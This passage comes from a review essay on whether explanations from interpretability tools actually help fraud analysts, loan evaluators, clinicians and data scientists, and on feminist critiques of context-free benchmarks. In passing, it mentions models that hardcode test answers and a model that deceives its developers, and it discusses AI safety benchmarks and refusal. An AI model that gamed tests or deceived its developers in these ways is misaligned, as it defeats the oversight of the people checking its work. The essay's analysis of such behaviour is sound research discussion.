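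The experiment also included two placebo conditions, in which the explanations looked real but contained no useful information. One highlighted randomly chosen features, and the other highlighted irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. If real explanations help only because people look more carefully when they see one, placebos should help just as much.

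| What the analysts saw | PDR (lower is better) | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 s |
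| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 s |

None of the three real explanations significantly changed PDR, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. PDR was slightly worse with each of them, and the random explanations did about as well as the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds per order respectively.

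Excluding the 600-second additions, the analysts took about 38 seconds per order with the score alone, 42 to 49 with real explanations, and 49 to 53 with placebos. The score saved a lot of time compared with data alone, mostly because analysts escalated 2.2% of orders instead of 5.9%.

The real explanations did make the analysts more confident in their decisions. With the score alone, they said they were sure of 24% of their decisions, and real explanations raised this by more than 10 percentage points. They were less confident with the placebos, and rated the available information lower than when they had only the data, even though they now had the score as well. So they could apparently tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, but this did not improve their decisions. A company that chose its tools by asking the analysts would probably have adopted the explanations.

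In interviews, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that they could find relevant information faster.

### Why the conclusion changed

The new measure alone does not account for the different conclusion about explanations, because explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in 2022 either. The lower fraud rate does not account for that lack of improvement. If half of the orders had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with real explanations.

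The largest change was in how well the analysts did with the score alone. In 2021, they declined 25% of the frauds and almost 20% of the legitimate orders, so they could barely tell the two apart. In 2022, they declined 49% of the frauds and 12% of the legitimate orders, so the explanations had a stronger baseline to improve on.

That baseline may have improved because a realistic fraud rate let the analysts rely on habits from their daily work, whereas the 2021 sample contained more than three times as much fraud as they were used to. Having already taken part in one such experiment may also have helped them. Being able to escalate difficult orders probably didn't help much, since they escalated only 2.2% of orders when they had the score. The two experiments can't separate these effects because the researchers changed all three at once. Repeating the 2022 experiment with only the fraud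 rate set back to 50% could isolate the effect of the fraud rate.

The choice of measure did affect how useful the model's score appeared. Showing analysts the score along with the data raised their accuracy by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.03), but PDR improved only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which Amarasinghe and colleagues did not consider appreciable. The analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught hardly any more fraud, and missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as declining a legitimate order of the same value.

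Approving every order would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. But assuming that fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, its PDR would have been about 13%, worse than the analysts' in any condition.

### How much the null result rules out

The 2022 experiment found no evidence of a benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, recalculated the analysts' PDR with 90% confidence intervals, which were 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% for TreeSHAP. These intervals are wide enough that TreeSHAP could still have reduced PDR by about two percentage points, or more than a fifth of the loss.

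The study included only three analysts, too few to represent the profession, although they were all the analysts available at this merchant. Amarasinghe and colleagues reanalyzed the decision times, adjusting for differences between the three, and still found the slowdowns.

That adjustment does not remove the effect of order. All the analysts saw the conditions in the same order, starting with data alone and ending with the placebos. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, so its longer times may partly reflect unfamiliarity. By the time they reached the placebos, they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. Practice is less likely to explain the overall slowdown, because the explanations came after the score-only condition and practice should have made the analysts faster.

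The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, which they considered an important difference from their normal work. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was worth following. Both experiments tested only lists of influential features, for one model at one merchant. They provide little evidence about other kinds of explanation, and none about tools that read a language model's activations.

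Martin and colleagues also tested whether a cheaper experiment could have predicted the result. They replaced the analysts with machine learning models trained to detect fraud from the same information. None of the three explanation methods gave these simulated users a statistically detectable advantage over having only the data and score. This fits the result with people and suggests that the explanations contained little extra information about fraud. But an experiment with too little data would also find no difference, so the agreement only weakly supports using simulations to choose explanations. The simulated users were no better than the fraud model's score at predicting which orders the analysts would decline.

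### Trials in lending

Some later experiments in lending did find a benefit. *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators could not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had explanations without extensive information, but when they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm alone. The combination apparently led them to reconsider cases and notice features they had overlooked, which sometimes allowed them to correct the algorithm's mistakes.

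This shows that people with explanations can add something to an algorithm, whereas the fraud experiments tested whether people with the score did better when they also had an explanation. The fraud analysts also had extensive information, with 112 features for each order, so combining such information with explanations does not always help.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment closer to the fraud studies. They varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that seeing these factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm substantially more often, but made their disagreements more selective and more often correct. Evaluators improved decisions mainly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to conflict, and too much disagreement with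 the algorithm made decisions worse. Collaboration between evaluators and the algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted.

Lu's account gives no effect sizes, and Lu and Zhang also wrote the microloan study, so the two results are not fully independent. They are still a reason not to conclude from the fraud experiments that explanations never help professionals. The choice of cases may explain the difference. According to Lu, the lending algorithm was already highly accurate, so an odd explanation may have stood out as a warning. The fraud analysts mostly saw orders for which the model's prediction was uncertain, where mixed reasons would be common.

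The benefit can also depend on what the decision-maker wants. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. A lender measuring only profit might consider the explanation a failure, while a regulator might consider it a success. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for predictions but avoided explanations.

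In a secondary experiment in the same study, participants undervalued explanations that improved their accuracy. The fraud analysts, by contrast, gained confidence from explanations that did not help them. People's opinions of an explanation are therefore an unreliable guide to whether it helps them.

Other recent experiments use lending only as a convenient setting. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses loan approval partly because most laypeople are familiar with it, and gave participants eleven features per applicant. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares a wider range of explanations than the fraud studies, including similar past applicants and changes that would have reversed the AI's prediction. But each participant made only eight decisions about simulated loan requests, after eight practice decisions.

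## Explanations shown to clinicians, data scientists and lay users

Regulators have called for medical AI models to come with explanations, hoping these will help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. The fraud and lending experiments did not test this directly, because nobody deliberately gave people a faulty model.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

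The clinicians saw two patients without help, then six with model predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that mattered to the model. The explanations exposed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

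| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, which was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit at the top of that interval would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. With the standard model, explanations added 1.5 points to the gain from the predictions, but the intervals for the gains with and without explanations overlap heavily.

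To use one of these explanations, a clinician has to look at the highlighting, realise that bone density has nothing to do with the lungs, guess that the model is using it as a sign of age, and then discount the prediction. The study doesn't show which of these steps failed. It also used written cases, so it can't show how clinicians would behave with their own patients.

### Explanations that make people agree more

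An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake. If a model gives yes-or-no advice, the accuracy of the people it advises is

accuracy = c·r + (1 − c)(1 − w)

where c is the share of advice that is correct, r is how often people follow correct advice, and w is how often they follow wrong advice. Over-reliance means that w is too high. Suppose an explanation makes people follow all advice 80% of the time instead of 70%. If the advice is always correct, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. If three quarters of it is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, and if half of it is correct, accuracy stays at 50%.

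*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped people diagnose strep throat remotely. The study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Persuading people to accept good advice is useful if they would otherwise ignore it, but the study can't show whether the same explanations would also persuade them to accept bad advice. Its discussion acknowledges that wrong advice could impair their performance.

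A recent review of medical imaging research, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with highlighting as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, then to 88.5% with the highlighting, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from the prediction, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

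Another of the eight found a clearer advantage for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to alter the model's answer. Its 118 participants rated them higher than two kinds of feature attribution for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, though, and their ratings don't show whether the explanations led to better diagnoses.

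A good trial would include faulty explanations as well as faulty advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, in which the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases without telling the doctors. This is the same kind of control as the placebo explanations shown to the fraud analysts, but ten cases are too few to support firm conclusions.

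### Predicting the model's answer and making the decision

Many studies ask people to predict what a model will do, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called forward simulation, instead of asking them to make real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this prediction task with an actual decision. Both experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients and was right 75% of the time.

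In the stand-in task, 183 online participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
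| Stand-in task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

Results on the stand-in task did not indicate that showing people similar meals would help them catch the AI's mistakes. People's preferences were no more reliable, because they reversed between the two tasks, and people making decisions preferred the explanation that left them more exposed to errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

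The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort. In the stand-in task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, whereas people making a decision could skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the stand-in task found the ingredient lists harder work, so people making decisions may have skipped the lists more often while taking them as a sign that the AI was competent. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure effort in the decision experiment. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as participants had in the stand-in task. Having to talk may have made them pay attention, but the result could also reflect who took part, since most were graduate students rather than online workers.

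Participants in the experiment were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with AI recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time, so even with explanations, they were no more accurate than the AI alone.

Which explanation is better also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing similar meals would give higher overall accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 83% of the time, and showing ingredient lists would give higher accuracy above that. The exact threshold deserves little weight, because the three-point advantage of ingredient lists when the AI was right was not significant.

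### Data scientists looking for planted problems

Data scientists have more reason to study an explanation, since understanding the model is part of their job. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers had introduced faults into the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

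Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function f can be a complicated curve, but it depends on only one feature, so a person can see from its graph exactly how the model uses that feature.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
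| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Income spikes at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features record the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| The categories for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| The data has three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

The two problems that most participants noticed are matters of common sense. Participants detected the four faults planted in the data in 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers asked about each affected feature and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. One participant saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Like the auditing agents that missed hardcoded test answers, this participant had the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. On average, participants rated their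 understanding of the graphs 5.6 out of 7.

In a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, Kaur and colleagues showed some participants scrambled explanations in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they considered the explanations just as reasonable and were no less willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. For each type of graph, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score meant. Several participants in the first study said they trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available.

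People using the GAM read the graphs more accurately and with less effort than people using SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the explanations were scrambled. In an exploratory analysis, people with more machine learning experience also read the graphs better and were less willing to deploy the model.

Neither part of the study had a group without tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped overall. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added this comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear graph may therefore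 make people stop looking too early.

### The same explanations with and without AI training

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no AI knowledge. Both groups watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots all made the same moves, but one gave reasons, one only stated its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was.

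The AI students had about twice the odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that gave numbers, and the online workers had about twice the odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that stated its moves. Many of the students thought they could use the numbers to find faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some of the online workers took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. They valued the plain statements because these confirmed that the robot was doing what it said.

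Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both the AI students and the online workers had unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the students had more. The evidence for this difference is mixed. The students rated the number robot as more intelligent than the one that stated its moves, while the online workers had no preference. But a direct comparison of the two groups' intelligence rankings of the number robot found no significant difference. The groups were similar in age and level of education, but they may have differed in ways other than AI training. Participants only ranked the robots, so the study doesn't show whether either group would rely on them unwisely.

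### Explanations written by language models

Participants overall ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, though friendliness was the only measure on which the online workers clearly preferred it to the robot that just stated its moves. Its reasons came from a neural translation system trained to explain the moves plausibly, as if a person had made them. The robot chose each move by picking the one with the highest number, and the reasons did not record that process. People can therefore prefer a fluent explanation that has little connection to the actual calculation.

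Language models can now write explanations of almost any system. *Can AI Help Explain AI* (2026) studies explanations that a language model writes for the graphs produced by interpretability tools. These could help, since so few of the data scientists could say what the graphs meant. But the paper studies perceived understanding and perceived trust, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people can prefer and trust an explanation that makes them worse at catching errors. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias. To establish that written explanations help, researchers would have to measure whether readers find more faults or make better decisions.

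### What each reader needs an explanation for

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts about them the system used and what would have changed the result. Counterfactual explanations suit this purpose, but there is little evidence that they work when people most need them. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites a study in which neither counterfactual nor factual explanations seemed appropriate when the AI's answer contradicted people's expectations. None of the experiments above measured whether an explanation helped anyone overturn a wrong decision.

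To debug a model, a data scientist needs an accurate idea of how it behaves, including where it behaves badly. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites evidence that people debug a system better when their idea of it more closely matches its actual behaviour. Asking people to predict the model's output may therefore be a more suitable test for data scientists than for people using the model's advice. Researchers can test debugging directly by planting faults in a model and comparing a group that looks for them with the interpretability tool to a group that looks without it.

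Clinicians need to know when to rely on a model, so a trial has to include wrong advice about as often as they would see it in practice. If the effects that Jabbour and colleagues measured held elsewhere, showing clinicians predictions alone would lower their accuracy once more than about 20% of the predictions came from a biased model. Adding explanations would raise that threshold to about 33%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but the differences behind it are small enough to be due to chance.

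## The argument from situated knowledge against context-free evaluation

Clinicians, data scientists and people refused a loan need different things from an explanation, and some methods that did well on one task did badly on another. A single quality score for a method hides these differences. Some critics go further and argue that no evaluation is neutral, because each one reflects somebody's position and purpose, whether or not the evaluators say so. Their argument comes from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how gender and other aspects of social position affect what people know.

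### Haraway and the god trick

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Haraway wanted to avoid two views of science. The first is that scientific claims are only moves in a struggle for power. Feminists had used this view to challenge biased research, but it gave them no grounds for calling their own accounts more accurate. The second is that scientists become objective by removing every trace of the observer, which Haraway calls "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere".

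Haraway compares knowledge with eyesight. Dogs see few colours but have a keen sense of smell, and insects see through compound eyes. People make a space probe's photograph of Jupiter by turning digital signals into a coloured picture, though the result may look like a plain record of the planet. Every eye and camera picks up some things and misses others. Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision".

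Haraway rejects relativism, the idea that all accounts are equally good. She considers it another version of the god trick, because people who treat all views as equal, like those who claim to see everything, avoid answering for any particular view. When people say where they are looking from, others can ask what they might have missed and compare their account with what is visible from elsewhere. Haraway wants faithful accounts of a real world, and thinks people can get closer to them by connecting limited views and criticising each one.

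When a company names the product on which it tested a detector, other people know which traffic the result describes and where to look for cases in which it fails. Stating a position in this way does not make the claim true, since the company may still have miscounted the errors.

### Harding's standpoint theory

Haraway thought that people with less power often have a better view of how a society works, though she warned against romanticising them or exempting their views from criticism. Harding (1993) turns this idea into a method in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*. She argues that some social positions are better starting points for research than others, and that researchers should start from the lives of marginalised people.

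One of her examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which freed men in the ruling groups for abstract work. Those men saw this care as something women did by nature. Researchers who start from women's lives treat it as work and ask why society assigns it to women, and the answer also concerns men, employers and the state.

According to Harding, the starting point matters because repeating a study exposes only the assumptions on which researchers differ. Suppose a detector catches 60% of attacks in real use. Three laboratories test it on the same collection of attacks, which are easier to catch than those in real traffic and add 10 points to every result. The laboratories' individual errors are −4, 0 and +4 points, so they report 66%, 70% and 74%. The average is 70%, which still includes the shared 10-point error, and the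 rough agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. Harding argues that repetition likewise fails to remove values and interests shared by a whole research community. These can affect which problems researchers choose and how they define their concepts, before any testing begins.

Her remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is to examine researchers and their assumptions as critically as the things they study. She doesn't claim that marginalised people are always right. Researchers draw questions from these people's lives but may find the answers elsewhere. They also don't have to belong to the group. Hegel was not a slave, but he argued that the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's position.

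This claim is stronger than Haraway's point that all views are partial, and it needs separate support for each subject. For example, a person refused a loan may quickly notice that an explanation recommends something impossible, but has no obvious advantage in judging whether a gradient-based method has found the right circuit.

### Purposes built into feature attribution

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, applied these ideas to SHAP and similar methods. They object to papers that call a property of explanations "desirable" without saying for whom or for what. SHAP is an example, because its developers hoped that its principles would apply to explanation methods in general. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players. It is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms, which makes the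 result look like the single correct answer. But Hancox-Li and Kumar point out that even game theorists had doubts about some of the axioms.

One of the axioms requires the scores for the features to add up to the model's output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

where φ₀ is the output for a baseline case and φᵢ is the score for feature i. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to applicants with both a steady job and a high income, and 0 to everyone else. The baseline applicant has neither. To explain a score of 1, the Shapley rule adds the two features in each possible order and averages their effects. Each feature contributes 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets 0.5.

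The axiom holds, since 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But an applicant with neither feature might conclude that a steady job alone would add half a point, when it would add nothing. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that a simple sum may suit some purposes, but object that it misleads people who read each number as the effect of changing one feature, especially when features interact.

Users of SHAP also have to decide how to treat features that go together. Suppose a second model looks only at income and gives 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. Half of the applicants have a high income, and they all live in the same postcode, where nobody else lives. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP has to divide the remaining 0.5 for an applicant with a high income:

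| Treatment of missing features | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the correlation ("interventional") | 0.5 | 0 |
| Use the correlation ("observational") | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both calculations are correct, but an engineer who wants to know which columns the model uses needs the first. Someone investigating whether lending decisions follow postcodes may find the second more useful, although it could wrongly suggest that the model uses postcodes.

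SHAP's developers recommended the interventional version for most uses. To support this, they tested how well loan applicants could lower their predicted risk by setting one feature at a time to its average. Hancox-Li and Kumar reply that real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others. The test therefore relied on an assumption about applicants' lives, and their objection comes from considering what an applicant could do with the explanation.

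They recommend testing explanations on real problems with the people who will use them, and involving people affected by a model's decisions in designing its explanations. They say researchers should treat universal benchmarks with extreme caution or avoid them, though they concede that removing context makes methods easier to compare. They count Doshi-Velez and Kim among those who hope for a universal benchmark, which is only partly fair, because Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted tests with real users and tasks.

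In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, a workshop paper on explainable AI, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) argue that explanations should give people "response-ability", the capacity to evaluate an AI system critically and respond to it. For someone refused a loan, this might mean learning which features lowered their score, why the lender uses the model, and what the explanation leaves out. The paper offers principles and no experiment, but researchers could build on the idea by measuring how often people succeed in overturning wrong decisions.

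### The argument in steps

These writers do not set out their case as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. Every evaluation uses particular inputs, particular users or a substitute for them, and a particular measure of success.
2. A method that does well under one combination of these can do badly under another.
3. A good score is therefore evidence about a different use only if there is reason to think the differences don't matter.
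4. A context-free evaluation does not specify a use, so it provides no such reason.
5. A good score on a context-free evaluation therefore does not, by itself, justify a claim that the method will work for a particular use.

Harding's theory adds two further steps:

6. Researchers tend to overlook assumptions they all share, and people affected by a system are well placed to notice some of them.
7. Those people should therefore help decide what an evaluation measures.

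The first five steps don't depend on feminist epistemology, and a statistician could accept all of them. The second is empirical and well supported. For example, explanations made fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions. The fourth is true only of the score, because a general benchmark can also document its inputs and measures, as MIB does for circuits, and readers can then judge how closely these match their own use.

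The sixth step has less support. Hancox-Li and Kumar themselves noticed the problem with one-feature changes, without reporting a study of loan applicants. This fits Harding's view that anyone can start from another person's situation, but it also suggests that researchers can sometimes find such assumptions without consulting the people affected. Neither Hancox-Li and Kumar nor Klumbytė and colleagues compare evaluations designed with affected people to those designed without them, which would be the most direct test.

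### Related criticisms of general tests

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five traps for people who design technology without considering its social context. In the portability trap, they assume a tool built for one social setting will work in another. Hancox-Li and Kumar see this in SHAP's software, which produces charts without requiring users to understand the method. The framing trap is to draw a system's boundary too narrowly. *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text on these traps, gives the example of a model that advises judges. The judge decides what happens to the defendant, so testing the model's predictions alone can't establish that the outcome is fair.

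Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticise benchmarks that claim to measure general ability. A benchmark contains a limited set of tasks and examples that somebody chose, so a high score alone is not enough to show general ability. This measurement problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the test's purpose. Even the 113 datasets in the improved version of sparse probing are a small sample of the things people might want to detect.

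Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model often lacks the information needed to prevent misuse. A phishing email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, with only the linked page being malicious. The model that writes the email doesn't have access to the page, so it can't reliably refuse such requests without also refusing to write legitimate emails. Even an accurate probe of the model's activations cannot detect a malicious link that the attacker adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners, to sit outside the model.

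Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material, and say that their argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse. Their argument has less bearing on a model that deceives its developers, because some of the missing information would then concern the model's own beliefs and goals, which white-box methods might help uncover.

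The broadest recent criticism is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews the literature and concludes that safety benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a system is safe to deploy. It argues that they neglect social context, cover too few risks, and do not estimate how likely real harms are. A model that refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a benchmark might cause very little or a great deal of harm in use, depending on how often people make such requests and what happens when the model complies.

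Other work supports parts of this criticism. The safety-benchmark developers who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) neither used such benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems nor maintained them over time. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that web search access affected models' output, and that measuring accuracy alone missed significant differences in performance. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends replacing or supplementing benchmark results with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a specific deployed system is safe. These papers concern AI safety tests in general, so they do not show that interpretability benchmarks have the same faults to the same degree.

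### Facts that do not depend on who asks

One objection is that what a network computes on a given input does not depend on anyone's social position. Two researchers who run GPT-2 small on the same prompt and make the same change to the same attention head will get the same result, whatever their backgrounds or purposes.

Haraway and Harding can accept this. Harding explicitly denies that contradictory claims, such as that the earth is flat and that it is round, can be equally true. She claims that natural scientists approach their objects through inherited concepts and questions. Circuit researchers have to choose the prompts, the kind of ablation and the measure. The circuit for the indirect object task scored 87% under the original procedure and well over 100% under a reasonable alternative. Both numbers are facts about GPT-2, but the statement that the circuit is faithful is incomplete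 without the procedure.

The name a feature gets depends on the observer. Annotators gave the same directions in BERT very different meanings after looking at different datasets. When researchers strengthened Anthropic's "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model sometimes refused a task, which few people would have guessed from the name. A different reader might have chosen a name that predicted this better. The observer's position therefore affects which hypotheses people consider, but experiments on the network can still test which name better predicts its behaviour.

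### What shared benchmarks are good for

Avoiding universal benchmarks would also mean giving up some of the field's most useful negative results. Guided backpropagation, for example, failed the test with random weights, which rules it out for anyone, doctor or engineer, who wants to know what a classifier's higher layers learned. Likewise, a measure that ranks a perfect SAE below flawed ones is a bad measure of SAE quality for any audience.

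These results carry over because the tests check for something every relevant use requires. A failure on a more specific test proves less. Edge attribution patching, for instance, did badly on networks with planted circuits but was competitive on ordinary language models. Failing a benchmark is therefore a good reason to reject a method for all uses only when the benchmark's users can explain why no use could tolerate the failure. The situated-knowledge argument is mainly about good scores, and it does not fully justify Hancox-Li and Kumar's advice to avoid benchmarks.

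The history of SAEBench also weakens Harding's claim that ordinary scientific methods detect shared assumptions only by luck. Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, showed that two of its measures were unreliable, and no outside group had to raise the question. But the faulty assumption was technical, and Harding is mostly concerned with social assumptions that benefit researchers or that they have no reason to notice.

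### Deciding which differences matter

No two hospitals have the same patients, and one hospital's patients change from week to week. If every difference in context could invalidate a result, nobody could use last week's trial to make a decision today. The critics therefore need a way to tell important differences from unimportant ones.

Haraway says that not just any partial perspective will do, and Harding recommends starting from marginalised lives, but neither provides a procedure for deciding whether a result from one setting applies in another. Klumbytė and colleagues believe their approach would require resisting scale and focusing on specific cases, and they leave open how far its methods could generalise.

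Some related criticisms are more precise. Narayanan and Kapoor identify a specific difference, the information that the model lacks, and explain how it causes errors. Researchers can also find such differences by experiment. The averaging probe in the Gemini study failed on long prompts because harmless tokens diluted the signal, so a developer can predict that other averaging probes will have the same problem. Theories of transportability are attempts to state in general terms which differences between populations matter.

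Without such an explanation, the situated-knowledge argument shows only that a result might fail in a new setting, which is a reason to test it there but not to expect failure.

### The cost of local studies

Even small local studies take a lot of experts' time. The second fraud experiment needed 3,500 decisions from professional analysts, yet it could not rule out that one explanation method reduced the merchant's losses by a fifth. Testing three methods with five kinds of user in 20 applications would require 300 comparisons, many with specialists who have little time.

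Researchers can reduce the work by using general tests to discard methods that fail a requirement common to all uses, and keeping local studies for the remaining methods and the decisions that matter most. They can also make local studies easier to compare by agreeing on how to report them. The fraud study's measure of lost revenue is a useful model, because another merchant could keep the formula and substitute its own costs. *Between Rigor and Reality* proposes collecting feedback from deployed systems to show when a benchmark needs revision, which would spread the work over time.

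Local studies can reduce the accountability that Haraway wanted. Rakuten's detector for personal data was tested on real messages, which is closer to its use than any public benchmark. But those messages are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or check how the company labelled the data. A public benchmark may be less relevant, but a critic with no access to the company can run it. For a claim that affects many people, a developer might need to provide both kinds of test and give an independent evaluator access to the private data.

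### Which claims the argument reaches

The argument from situated knowledge applies less strongly to claims about a network than to the other three kinds of claim about interpretability. It requires researchers to state their inputs, interventions and measures, and to treat the names of features as hypotheses. It gives no reason to doubt a replicated result about a circuit merely because some audience has no use for it.

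The argument partly applies to claims about detectors. Once someone has fixed the labels, the threshold and the population, the share of cases a detector misses is a matter of fact. But the labels can reflect a point of view. In the study of high-stakes conversations, GPT-4o decided which conversations counted as high-stakes. A person with very little money might consider a question about a small bank charge high-stakes, and a detector could score well on the benchmark while missing such questions.

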